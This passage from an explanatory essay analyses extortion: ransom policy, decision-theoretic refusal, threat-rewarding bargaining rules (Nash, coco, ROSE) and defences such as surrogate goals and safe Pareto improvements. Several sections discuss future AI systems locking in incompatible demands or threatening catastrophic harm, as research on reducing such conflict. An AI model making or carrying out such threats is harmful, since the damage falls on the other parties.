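This calculation leaves out the 87 people whom refusal would save from being kidnapped, and anyone the terrorists would use the ransom money to kill. Ransom money matters more to some groups than to others. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* estimates that ransoms provided at most 4 per cent of ISIS's income in 2014. But in the 1970s, Argentina's guerrillas could raise $1 million with one kidnapping, while Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much.

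### Italy freezes families' money

A hostage's family will usually pay if it can, whatever the government's policy. In March 1991 Italy tried to prevent such payments with a law that required the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnapping victims and their close relatives. Magistrates had previously been free to decide whether to do this. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping.

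Kidnappings for ransom had almost disappeared by the late 1990s, but the law probably caused little of the decline. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, found that Italy averaged 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and only ten a year from 1985 to 1994. Most of the decline therefore came before the law. Barbieri and Mete give more weight to political pressure on the government, which responded with harsher prison terms and armed force. In one operation at Luino, officers killed an entire gang before it could carry out an abduction. The drugs trade had also become a safer way for the mafia to make money.

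Families probably continued to pay ransoms after 1991. Barbieri and Mete think the state itself had used secret funds to pay intermediaries and didn't stop as soon as the law passed. They admit that nobody can document such payments properly.

Detotto and colleagues studied how long kidnappings lasted in Sardinia, using 134 cases between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. The law had no significant effect in their main analysis. When they allowed for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings, cases after the law were significantly shorter. Kidnappings after 1991 also tended to be either very short or very long, at around 200 days. Some kidnappers may have taken what they could before the police froze any assets, for example by marching a victim to a cash machine. Others may have had to wait while families secretly borrowed from friends.

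Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, so the evidence is thin. The study also leaves out 28 victims who died, so it can't show whether the law led to more deaths. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, warn that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces kidnappings but could lead to more deaths. Barbieri and Mete found no marked change in the national death rate up to 1995, apart from a brief rise in 1989, but by then there were few kidnappings left to measure.

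### Objections to refusing

The most obvious objection is that refusing sacrifices current hostages to protect people who may never be kidnapped. *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that governments should pay, and questions whether refusing makes a country's citizens less attractive targets. Defenders of refusal reply that future hostages, though still unidentified, matter just as much as present ones. This is a good reply if refusal prevents enough kidnappings, but the evidence that it does is uncertain.

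There may also be a way to protect both groups. In kidnappings within the United States, the FBI has traditionally let families pay ransoms and used the contact to track down the kidnappers. Arrest rates approached 100 per cent, and kidnapping for ransom became rare. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups does more to reduce kidnapping than any policy on concessions. In Brazil, guerrillas kidnapped the German ambassador in June 1970 and the Swiss ambassador that December. The government released 40 prisoners for the first and 70 for the second, which suggests that concessions invited larger demands. But it also destroyed the guerrilla groups, using mass arrests and torture. Uruguay refused similar demands, and kidnappings continued there until the army crushed the Tupamaros. Few people would want to copy these methods, but the FBI's record suggests that lawful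 policing can also work where the police can reach the kidnappers.

Another objection is that governments don't keep their word. According to War on the Rocks, President Reagan said in 1985 that "America will never make concessions to terrorists." His administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. As some hostages came home, the kidnappers took others, so they always had more to trade. Secret deals also make refusal look more successful than it is. When the Tupamaros freed the British ambassador in 1971 after eight months, people saw it as a victory for Britain's policy of refusing to pay, but in 2002 a newspaper reported that the kidnappers had received £42,000.

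A policy of refusing ransom can still deter kidnappers despite occasional lapses if it makes payment unlikely enough. Governments have weakened deterrence more by letting families pay. An American official reportedly told the family of James Foley, whom ISIS later beheaded, that they could face prosecution if they paid a ransom. In 2015 President Obama said the government wouldn't prosecute families. This was humane, but a kidnapper who believes the government will never pay can still hope for money from the family.

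Threateners may also carry out threats to make an example of someone who refuses. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives the example of an extortionist with twenty targets who may want one to resist, because punishing that one will frighten the other nineteen into paying. Alice would lose 5 by carrying out one threat and gain 30 from each concession, so punishing one target could bring her 570 from the other nineteen. Jenkins thinks that terrorists may sometimes kill American hostages partly to pressure other governments whose citizens they hold.

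Punishing a refusal is useful to Alice only if another target will give in. If all twenty refused, she would lose 5 each time she carried out a threat and gain nothing. A lone refuser is therefore in the worst position, because he is the best person to make an example of and the others will still pay.

### When the target might mistake an offer for a threat

A government can easily recognise a kidnapping as a threat, because it knows the hostage would otherwise be free. Even so, the United States has had trouble applying a consistent rule. It refuses to trade prisoners with terrorists but trades them with wartime enemies, including the Taliban, which it hadn't designated as a terrorist group when it exchanged prisoners for the captured soldier Bowe Bergdahl. Jenkins notes that foreigners may not understand such distinctions.

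For people with different moral views, telling threats from offers is much harder, and mistakes can make them miss good trades. Suppose accepting a proposal would leave Bob 10 better off if it is an honest offer and 30 worse off if it is a threat. If he could refuse without risking harm to the animals, he should accept when the chance that it is a threat is less than one in four. But if he is known to accept doubtful proposals, people like Alice will try to make their threats look like offers.

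Bob also has to convince others that he will refuse, and some of Ellsberg's techniques for threateners could help him. He could put his money in a trust that forbids payments to anyone who threatens animals, much as Italy tried to put families' money out of reach. The trustees would have to decide what counts as a threat, and they might turn down a farmer who honestly wanted payment to open his cages.

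Refusal is riskier when the threatened harm is very large. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as the concession, the critical risk is only 0.1 per cent. If threateners carry out one in ten of the threats that people refuse, a policy of refusing has to prevent more than 99 per cent of threats to be worthwhile. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to protect the long-term future by never giving in, because some possible threats involve far more harm than a kidnapper can do.

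### The argument from decision theory

The reason given so far for refusing is that it discourages later threats. Some decision theorists think a target should refuse even if nobody will ever threaten it again.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that will have the best effects. Once Alice has threatened Bob, refusing can't undo the threat, so he should pay if the chance that she will carry it out is above his critical risk. Under functional and updateless decision theory, roughly, Bob should instead follow the policy that would have the best results overall, counting the situations in which Alice predicts his answer and leaves him alone.

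We can return to the target who loses 20 by conceding and 100 if the threatener carries out the threat. Suppose the threatener predicts the target's answer correctly with probability a, makes a threat only when he expects a concession, and always carries it out if he meets a refusal. Someone whose policy is to concede loses 20a on average, and someone whose policy is to refuse loses 100(1 − a). Refusing is better if

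100(1 − a) < 20a

which is true when a is greater than five sixths, or about 83 per cent. If the threatener is right nine times in ten, the refuser loses 10 on average and the conceder loses 18. If he is right only seven times in ten, the refuser loses 30 and the conceder 14.

A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation and advise the target to bind itself to refuse before any threat arrives. Decision theorists disagree about what a target should do if it receives a threat before binding itself. The causal theorist thinks it would be foolish to lose 100 to avoid paying 20, since the benefits of being a refuser come only in situations that didn't happen. Opponents reply that a good predictor will threaten the targets who reason this way.

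The argument for refusing works only if the threatener can predict the target well and bases the decision to threaten on that prediction. Kidnappers who haven't heard of a government's policy, don't believe it or mainly want publicity don't meet these conditions. Ordinary people also can't easily prove that they would refuse, because anyone can claim they would. Agents that can inspect each other's programs, like those DiGiovanni and Clifton consider, would fit the argument better.

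Refusing to give in might not deter even a perfect predictor. Alice could foresee that Bob will refuse but still commit to threatening him, hoping that he will foresee this and give in. If he has also committed to refusing, she will hurt the animals.

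## Bargaining rules that reward threats and rules that do not

Alice and Bob might agree beforehand on a rule for dividing the gains from cooperating, instead of binding themselves to threaten or refuse. But under some well-known rules, a party gets a larger share because it is able to hurt the other, even if it never does.

### Nash's model of bargaining with threats

The mathematician John Nash, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases where the parties can make threats. In his model, each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The parties then bargain, knowing both commitments, and must carry them out if they don't agree.

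Suppose that value is transferable, meaning that the parties can pay each other in something worth the same to both, such as money. They will then choose whatever produces the largest total, S, and share equally what they gain by not failing. If failure would leave Alice with a and Bob with b, that gain is S − a − b, and Alice receives

a + (S − a − b)/2 = (S + a − b)/2

If neither makes a threat, a and b are both zero and each gets half of S. But suppose Alice can do Bob harm h at a cost of c to herself. Once she commits to doing so, failure is worth −c to her and −h to him, and she receives

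(S + h − c)/2

For example, if S is 100, h is 60 and c is 10, failing to agree would leave Alice at −10 and Bob at −60. Agreeing therefore gains them 170 in total, or 85 each. Alice ends up with 75 and Bob with 25, although she never carries out her threat. Without the threat, they would have had 50 each.

Alice gains from the threat whenever h is greater than c. Each extra unit of harm raises her share by half a unit, and each extra unit of cost lowers it by the same amount. Even without a joint project, when S is zero, Bob pays her 25 not to carry out the threat.

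Because of the project, Bob still gets 25 more than if he had never met Alice, so asking whether he would be better off without her does not reveal this threat. He falls below zero only if h − c is greater than S.

If Bob can also do harm k to Alice at a cost of d to himself, and both make threats, she receives

(S + (h − c) − (k − d))/2

With k at 40 and d at 10, Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 40, so Bob regains 15 by making his threat. If he could match her threat exactly, they would return to 50 each, but failing to agree would then leave each of them at −70 instead of zero.

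They may also have to pay for the means to make threats. Suppose that neither can yet hurt the other, and that either can buy a weapon like Alice's for 15. These are their final positions, with Alice's first:

| | Bob doesn't buy | Bob buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice doesn't buy** | 50, 50 | 25, 60 |
| **Alice buys** | 60, 25 | 35, 35 |

Alice and Bob each gain 10 by buying, whatever the other does, so they both buy and end up with 35 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one the two political donors faced.

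Nash had to assume that something would force the parties to carry out their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives his solution a firmer foundation and extends it to parties who deal with each other repeatedly, for whom enforcement is much less of a problem. This suggests that hard bargainers might arrive at something like Nash's split even if nobody proposed it as a rule.

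### What separates extortion from trade in practice

Of the 170 that Alice and Bob gain by agreeing, 100 comes from the project and 70 from avoiding damage that Alice created the risk of. Nash's formula splits both parts equally between them, which is why Baumann could say that extortion has the same payoffs as ordinary bargaining. In his example of the button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500, Nash's formula would give Alice $4,750 instead of the $1,000 she demanded.

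In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann looks for the difference between trade and extortion in what happens before and after a deal. A good trade attracts more trade, whereas giving in to a threat attracts more threats. People try to make trade easier in advance, but potential targets try to make extortion harder, for example by putting their wealth into knowledge, which is no use to a threatener, or by promising to help each other. A threatener may also lose the chance to trade with the target later.

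Targets can sometimes retaliate, and Baumann thinks retaliation, including legal punishment, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. He gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is sure to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. She is now risking $2,500 to gain $1,000, so she needs to be much more confident that he will pay.

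Under Nash's formula, however, Bob's button only lowers his payment from $4,750 to $4,250. The formula assumes that the parties always reach an agreement, so what Alice would lose in a fight affects only how much Bob pays. In practice, Alice also has to worry that the fight might happen, and that worry probably protects Bob more than the $500 reduction does.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found that when two parties know all the payoffs and can pay each other, the solutions proposed by Nash and several other game theorists give the same answer. They call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, and give a simple way to calculate it. Each party starts with half of the largest total payoff the two could achieve together. They then imagine a contest in which each tries to come out as far ahead of the other as possible,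 and the loser pays the winner half the difference between their payoffs in that contest.

In the project example, Alice and Bob each start with 50. Alice's best move in the contest is to press the button, which leaves her at −10 and Bob at −60. She is 50 ahead, so he pays her 25, and the result is again 75 to 25.

Kalai and Kalai's own example is more benign. Two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where there are 40 hot dogs to sell, and a beach, where there are 100. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. They earn the most in total, $240, if the first goes to the airport and makes $40 while the second goes to the beach and makes $200. In the contest, both go to the beach, where the first makes $50 and the second makes $100. The coco value therefore gives the first seller $120 − $25 = $95 and the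 second $145, so the second pays the first $55 to stay at the airport.

This seems reasonable because neither seller is threatening the other. Without a deal, both would go to the beach simply to make the most money. Alice, by contrast, would never press the button if it couldn't affect what Bob paid her.

The coco value does not reward every threat. Kalai and Kalai consider a player who can cut the other's payoff from 2 to 0 when cooperation would give each of them 2. If doing so would not lower the player's own payoff, the coco value awards the player 3 of the 4 units. If it would lower the player's own payoff by more than it lowers the other's, the player gets only 2. But the coco value still rewards threats like Alice's, which would do a lot of damage at little loss to the threatener.

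The pseudonymous blogger Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that the coco value encourages people to invent ways of hurting each other. Someone who acquires a way to do $1,000 of harm, and doesn't care whether they use it, can collect $500 for not using it. Diffractor blames one of the axioms Kalai and Kalai use to derive their formula, that gaining an extra option never reduces a party's share. One might reject this axiom after considering two drivers heading toward each other, one of whom has no steering wheel. The other driver, if sensible, will swerve. But if the first driver gets a steering wheel, the other can reasonably ask them to do some of the swerving, so the extra option leaves the first driver worse off. Similarly, Bob might pay a lot to escape harm that Alice can't help doing, but be unwilling to pay if she could simply stop.

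The coco value also requires the parties to put every outcome into a common currency and to know what each of them could do to the other. Kalai and Kalai allow for some private information, but only about facts that both parties can check afterwards, such as the weather at the beach. They exclude facts that may stay private forever, such as how much someone enjoys owning a work of art. How much Bob minds animal suffering is such a fact, and he would have good reason to pretend that he hardly minds it.

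### Rules that remove the reward

The simplest remedy is to measure each party's gains from what they would have if the other didn't exist. In the project example, both would have zero, so they get 50 each and Alice's button makes no difference. To apply this rule, they only need to know what the project is worth and what each could do alone.

This rule fails when one party's ordinary business harms the other. Suppose Alice's farm earns her an extra 30 from cramped cages, which Bob considers as bad as losing 60. Without each other, Alice would have 30 and Bob would have zero. If she opens the cages, their payoffs add up to zero, so no payment can leave both at least that well off. The rule therefore allows no deal, and the animals stay in the cages even though Bob would pay more than Alice would lose.

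Another remedy is to ignore anything a party would do only for leverage. Diffractor suggests a fallback in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. Alice wouldn't press the button, because she would lose 10 by doing so, so the button doesn't affect the fallback. She would keep the cages, so the fallback is 30 for her and −60 for Bob. Opening the cages gains 30 in total, which they split equally, so Bob pays her 45.

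Both results seem right, but the parties now have to agree on what Alice really wants. Bob pays her 30.5 if the cages earn her 1 and nothing if they cost her 1. A very small change in her preferences is worth about 30 to her, and one commenter on Diffractor's post notes that the parties would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. This is like the man who starts eating meat in order to be paid to stop, but a change in preferences is even harder to detect than a change in behavior.

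There may also be several fallbacks in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the other does. If two drivers are heading towards each other, each should swerve if the other won't, and each prefers the fallback in which the other swerves. A commenter suggests using what has actually happened when bargaining failed to choose the fallback. That would give the parties some evidence to argue from, but it would reward people with a record of carrying out their threats.

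### The ROSE value

Later in 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. The name stands for random-order surplus extraction. Each party works out how much it could claim if it moved first, assuming that the other would then do whatever suited itself best. The first mover can pay the other just enough to do what produces the largest total instead. Its claim is therefore that total minus what the other could get by suiting itself. If A and B are Alice's and Bob's claims, she receives

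(S + A − B)/2

Suppose the project pays each of them 50 directly. If Alice moves first and leaves the button alone, the total is 100 and Bob can get 50 by doing what is best for himself, so her claim is 100 − 50 = 50. If she presses it, the total falls by 70 to 30, and the most Bob can get falls by 60 to −10, so her claim is 30 − (−10) = 40. The harm to Bob cancels out, and pressing the button only reduces her claim by the 10 it costs her. Bob's claim is also 50, so they split the project equally.

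The table shows what Alice gets under each rule in three situations. The last is another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, in which one party can spend $1 to give the other $3.

| Rule | Project, with Alice's button | Farm with cramped cages | Spending $1 to give Bob $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco value | 75 | 45 | 1 |
| Fallback is the other's absence | 50 | No deal, so she keeps 30 | 1 |
| Fallback is what each would really do | 50 | 45 | 1 |
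| ROSE value | 50 | 30 | 0 |

When Bob can only pay, the ROSE value gives Alice only what she could have got by doing what she liked best. He pays her exactly the 30 she loses by opening the cages. If the cages earned her only 1, he would pay only 1, so she would gain almost nothing by learning to like them. This is the same idea as paying factories only what it costs them to burn their waste gas.

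The disadvantage is that people who do good also make no profit. Alice gets back the $1 she spent to help Bob, and he keeps the remaining $2. A baker would get about a cent for a loaf that would otherwise be thrown away, however hungry the customer. To recover the cost of the flour, the baker would have to take orders before baking. Victoria and Paul might still make their deal under such a rule, but people would have little reason to look for ways to help others whose values they don't share.

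Both parties also need to know all the payoffs, since Diffractor hasn't found a version of the ROSE value for private information. Diffractor's easier rule of thumb is that a deal should be better for both parties than tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome, with the loser free to walk away if that outcome would be worse for them than no deal.

### Threats that depend on what the target does

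Diffractor calls the ROSE value threat-resistant rather than threat-proof because it protects only against harm that the target suffers regardless of what the target does. The threats that matter most here are conditional, like Alice's threat to hurt the animals only if Bob refuses.

Suppose Alice can set her weapon to go off only if Bob keeps his 50 from the project. He then ends up at −10 if he keeps it and at zero if he hands it over. He does better to hand it over, so the most he can get by acting in his own interest is zero, and Alice's claim rises to 100. Bob's claim is still 50, so Alice receives (100 + 100 − 50)/2 = 75, the same as under the coco value.

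The ROSE value does limit how much an agent can gain from such threats. If Alice could do Bob 1,000 units of harm instead of 60, while still losing 10 herself, the coco value would give her 545 and leave him at −445. The ROSE value would still give her 75, because her share depends on what she could take from the project rather than on how badly she could hurt him. This limit would be especially valuable against the very large threats that might be possible in the long-term future.

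Ray and Vohra (2024) limit a different kind of threat in a similar way. When several parties bargain, some of them may threaten to leave and work together. Under Ray and Vohra's rule, such a threat only restricts how the total can be divided and doesn't change the starting point for the division. Suppose three partners share 120 equally, and none of them could earn anything alone. If two of them could make 70 without the third, their threat changes nothing, because they already get 80. If they could make 90, they must receive 90 between them, and the third gets 30.

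### Two demands for 60 per cent

All these rules assume that the parties bargain before they commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that compete for the same resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of it, but the other cannot verify this immediately. Both may therefore bind their successors before either learns what the other has done, and their demands would then total 120 per cent of the resource.

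It might seem that each could avoid this by demanding 60 per cent unless the other has already made an incompatible commitment. Suppose that a clash leaves both with nothing, that a flexible agent accepts 40 when it meets a locked-in demand for 60, and that two flexible agents get 50 each. One agent's payoffs are then:

| | Other is flexible | Other has locked in |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 50 | 40 |
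| **Lock in** | 60 | 0 |

An agent does better to lock in if the chance that the other has locked in is below 20 per cent. If each agent locks in one time in five, neither can do better by changing, and they clash 4 per cent of the time. But if each is confident that the other will give way, both lock in and are certain to clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the same reason for doubting that conditional commitments would solve the problem. An agent may fear that if it is known to back down, others will demand more.

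Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, has suggested a way to back down without encouraging greedy demands. If an agent thinks 50 per cent is fair and another demands 60, the first can accept the remaining 40 slightly less than five times in six and otherwise refuse, leaving both with nothing. The agent demanding 60 then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share. The agent facing the demand gets about 33 on average, instead of the 40 it could have had by always accepting, so it has to commit to this policy and make the commitment known.

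The policy works best if both agents agree on what is fair, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that even advanced AI systems might not. If each sincerely believes that it deserves 60 and the other 40, each will accept the other's demand slightly less than two times in three, and more than a third of their deals will fail. The policy also can't help two agents that have both committed unconditionally to their demands. For these reasons the center is more interested in safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain so that all of them are better off whatever their original strategies were.

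Making commitments easier to see would also help. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a party that claims resources and another that sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. In the model, conflict sometimes occurs even though each party knows what the other wants, and it is more likely when claims are harder to observe. When both parties make claims, each does better if its own claims are easier for the other to see, so each has a selfish reason to be open about its demands.

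### Whether a party with leverage would agree

Alice gets 75 from the project under Nash's rule and 50 under a rule that ignores her button, so she has a reason to oppose switching to the second rule. Baumann expects people on average to favour measures against extortion, because extortion destroys value overall. But he notes that someone who is confident they will make threats and never face them may not favour such measures.

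Suppose that talks about the project fail one time in ten, and any threat is then carried out. On average, a party with a button gets 66.5 and its target gets 16.5. Without threats, each would get 45. The best time to adopt a ban on threats is before anyone has built a weapon, because people who don't yet know which of them will have the button should prefer a ban unless they think their own chance of having it is above 57 per cent.

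If Alice already has the button, Bob could pay her to accept the ban. She would want at least 21.5, and he would pay up to 28.5. At a price of 25, the ban leaves both better off because it removes the risk of a fight. But Bob then has only 20 left, not much more than the 16.5 he could expect under threat, and everyone else learns that they can profit by building a weapon and being paid to give it up.

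People with different moral views may also know in advance who is likely to be threatened. Someone who cares about little besides money has less to fear from moral threats than Bob does. But they could still lose money to ordinary extortion, so they might accept a ban that covered both. Baumann also points out that people can object to extortion itself without caring about the particular harm. This would matter most to people with unusual values, because few others would have any other reason to defend them.

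## Surrogate goals: giving a threatener something harmless to threaten

A bargaining rule that ignores threats protects Bob only if Alice accepts it, and she has a reason not to. Bob can adopt a surrogate goal without her agreement. He adds a goal that someone can thwart without doing any harm, and he takes threats against it exactly as seriously as threats against the animals. Alice can still demand money and will get it as often as before. But if she threatens the new goal and he refuses to pay, carrying out her threat won't hurt any animals.

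Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann published the first account a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. He imagines a man threatening to kill a woman unless she gives him money. She decides to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The man can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She might still pay, because the sphere would horrify her, but if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

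Few people could make themselves dread something as harmless as a sphere. Baumann suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books may work a little like surrogate goals for the success of a country or religion, though presumably nobody developed them for that purpose. He thinks the method is more realistic for advanced AI systems, whose designers could give them a surrogate goal from the start.

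### What Bob saves

Suppose Alice demands $40. Bob minds the animals' suffering as much as he would mind losing $100, and hurting them costs Alice $10. He concedes 70 per cent of the time, and she always carries out a threat that he refuses. On average, Bob loses

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58

and Alice gains

0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25

Now suppose Bob also responds in the same way to a threat by Alice to burn $10 of her own money.

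| Average result in dollars | Alice threatens the animals | Alice threatens to burn $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss from concessions | 28 | 28 |
| Bob's loss from executed threats | 30 | 0 |
| Bob's total loss | 58 | 28 |
| Alice's gain | 25 | 25 |

Alice gains the same amount either way, so she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob can give her a reason by treating a threat to burn $9 like a threat to the animals that would cost her $10 to carry out. On average, she then gains $25.30 by threatening to burn money, and he still loses $28. CLR calls this kind of policy concession-equivalent and points out that a target can follow it without changing what it values.

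Bob still loses the $28 in concessions, and Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't solve this problem. Surrogate goals help most when executed threats cause most of the harm. In the earlier calculation for the long-term future, 2 per cent of resources went to executed threats and brought the total value down to −0.02. If threateners had wasted those resources instead, the total would have been 0.98. But surrogate goals wouldn't help the group that gave up a tenth of its resources to each of 22 threateners.

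### Baumann's conditions

The new goal shouldn't interfere with Bob's other goals, which is why Baumann chose a sphere so specific that nobody would make one by accident. Bob could go further and object to the sphere only if someone made it to carry out a threat. He would then have to distinguish threats from trades, which Baumann considers quite difficult. An odd goal makes this easier. Hardly anyone wants such a sphere for its own sake, so someone who offers not to make one for a fee is almost certainly making a threat.

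Bob should also choose something unrelated to what he already cares about. If he chose to dread the deaths of wild birds, Alice could thwart both goals with one act. Even if the goals are unrelated, she might threaten the animals and the sphere together to put more pressure on him. Baumann suggests that Bob dread larger spheres more, without limit, so that Alice can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one.

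Alice must believe that Bob really minds platinum spheres. People usually judge what others value by what they do, but a surrogate goal that doesn't interfere with Bob's life won't change what he does. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that credibility and non-interference therefore conflict. Bob could campaign against the spheres to prove he is sincere, but this would waste money. He can also announce the goal more easily before he adopts it, because once he dreads spheres he has a reason to keep quiet about them. AI systems whose goals others can inspect might avoid these problems.

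Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar idea independently, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to protect that goal with another surrogate. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals. He added that an agent using updateless decision theory wouldn't need new goals, because it could act as if it had them whenever that was the best policy.

Baumann also wants surrogate goals to leave threats about as profitable as before. If a surrogate goal makes threats less profitable, threateners might hurt the animals to punish Bob for adopting it. If it makes threats more profitable, he will face more of them. The law could make them more profitable. As Sachs found, some American extortion laws cover threats to other people's property but not to one's own, so Alice might be able to legally threaten to burn her own money. If fear of prosecution had previously stopped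 her from threatening Bob, his surrogate goal would cost him $28 on average without saving him anything.

Private information makes this balance harder to achieve. Suppose Bob thinks that hurting the animals would cost Alice $10, but she owns a farm and could do it for $5. She would gain $26.50 on average by threatening the animals, compared with $25.30 by threatening to burn $9. Bob could get her to threaten money instead by taking threats to burn only $4 just as seriously, since these would earn her $26.80. But this would also attract people for whom hurting animals is expensive. Someone who would have to spend $100 to hurt them would lose $2 on average by making the original threat, but would now gain $26.80 by threatening to burn money.

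### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) develop a more general mathematical version of the idea. They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that discover oil in the desert between them. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert. If both commissions send armies to claim it, the countries fight a devastating war.

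The parliaments could instead tell the commissions to raise no armies, but reward them as though two competing claims still led to war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Countries' payoffs with armies | Commissions' rewards without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
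| Only Bobbesia claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same rewards as before, so they should make the same choices. Whatever the commissions choose, the countries do better if the claims clash and no worse otherwise, so the agreement is a safe Pareto improvement.

This reasoning requires two assumptions. First, the commissions never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect their other choices. Without an agreement, disarming is such an option, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Each parliament's instructions must therefore apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones. Second, the commissions play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that this second assumption may fail when labels or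 context affect people's choices. A commission might take a pretend war less seriously than a real one, even for the same reward.

The parliaments don't have to predict what the commissions will do. Suppose each expects the other country to back down, leaving its own country with a payoff of 2. No fixed division could satisfy both, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 2, but both should still accept the safe Pareto improvement. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission sends an army one time in four. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country's average payoff is 0.75, which the agreement would raise to 1.

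There may be several safe Pareto improvements. For example, another version might give Aliceland the desert peacefully whenever both sides claim it, but Bobbesia would prefer the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept whichever version the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In bargaining games like this one, every such version removes the war, so both countries should still gain.

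*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, a later paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), extends the theory to an outsider who chooses which of two games others will play. This could help someone compare bargaining rules without knowing exactly how people would behave under each.

### Replacing conflicts with tokens and payments

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study a different way to replace a conflict. The players commit to what they will really do after each combination of moves in a "token game". They then play that game, for example by secretly writing down their moves and revealing them.

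In one example, two drivers play a game of chicken. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver never concedes by default, because they always do better by swerving.

With side payments, the drivers can use this option to move every payoff halfway towards 5. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second really concedes and the first pays the second 3, so they get 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which both really dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Each then gets −2 on average, which is halfway from −9 to 5. The new game has the same structure as the original, so the drivers should write down the moves they would have made in the original.

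An outside investor can also help. Suppose the second driver can't concede, so that every outcome is worth a total of 6 except the crash, which is worth −18. The drivers commit to choosing an outcome worth 6 whatever they write, and to making payments that give each of them the payoff for the written moves. If both write "dare", 24 is left over, and it goes to an investor who bought the right to it in advance. An investor who expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six would pay up to two thirds of a unit for this right, and the drivers can share the price. If both write "dare", each driver still ends up with −9 plus a share of the price, but the loss is now a payment to the investor instead of damage from a crash.

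Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. Payments also made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since they can shift gains from one player to the other. We can't tell from these results how often the methods would work for real threats, whose payoffs aren't randomly chosen.

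### Whether each side would take part

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when safe Pareto improvements can reduce the losses from failed bargaining between agents that form expectations about each other. The agents bargain through programs that can respond to each other. Under a method called renegotiation, each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands lead to conflict, the programs look for an outcome that both prefer to it.

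CLR gives an example in which two agents bargain over the values of a future AI. One demands half the influence over those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Neither gives way, so the device goes off. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, they fight for control without the device being used. Both prefer this to the device going off.

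According to CLR, DiGiovanni and his colleagues identify conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. Their method ensures that no agent does worse than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. The agents must commit independently, and each must be able to check how the others' programs would have responded to different programs. Each must also not expect its willingness to renegotiate to make those who refuse to take part bargain harder against it. CLR argues that this last condition is reasonable if an agent withholds the better outcome from anyone who does bargain harder. It adds that one of the paper's algorithms needs correcting because it offers such an outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

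CLR's unpublished work suggests that the argument may hold even if the commitments aren't independent, but this isn't settled. Alice might announce her commitment before Bob makes his, hoping to influence him. This would make it riskier for Bob to wait before offering to renegotiate.

### When conflict becomes cheaper

If conflict does less damage, agents may demand more, much as insured drivers may take more risks. The two agents who could each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource illustrate this danger. When a clash left both with nothing, each locked in its demand one time in five and received 48 per cent of the resource on average.

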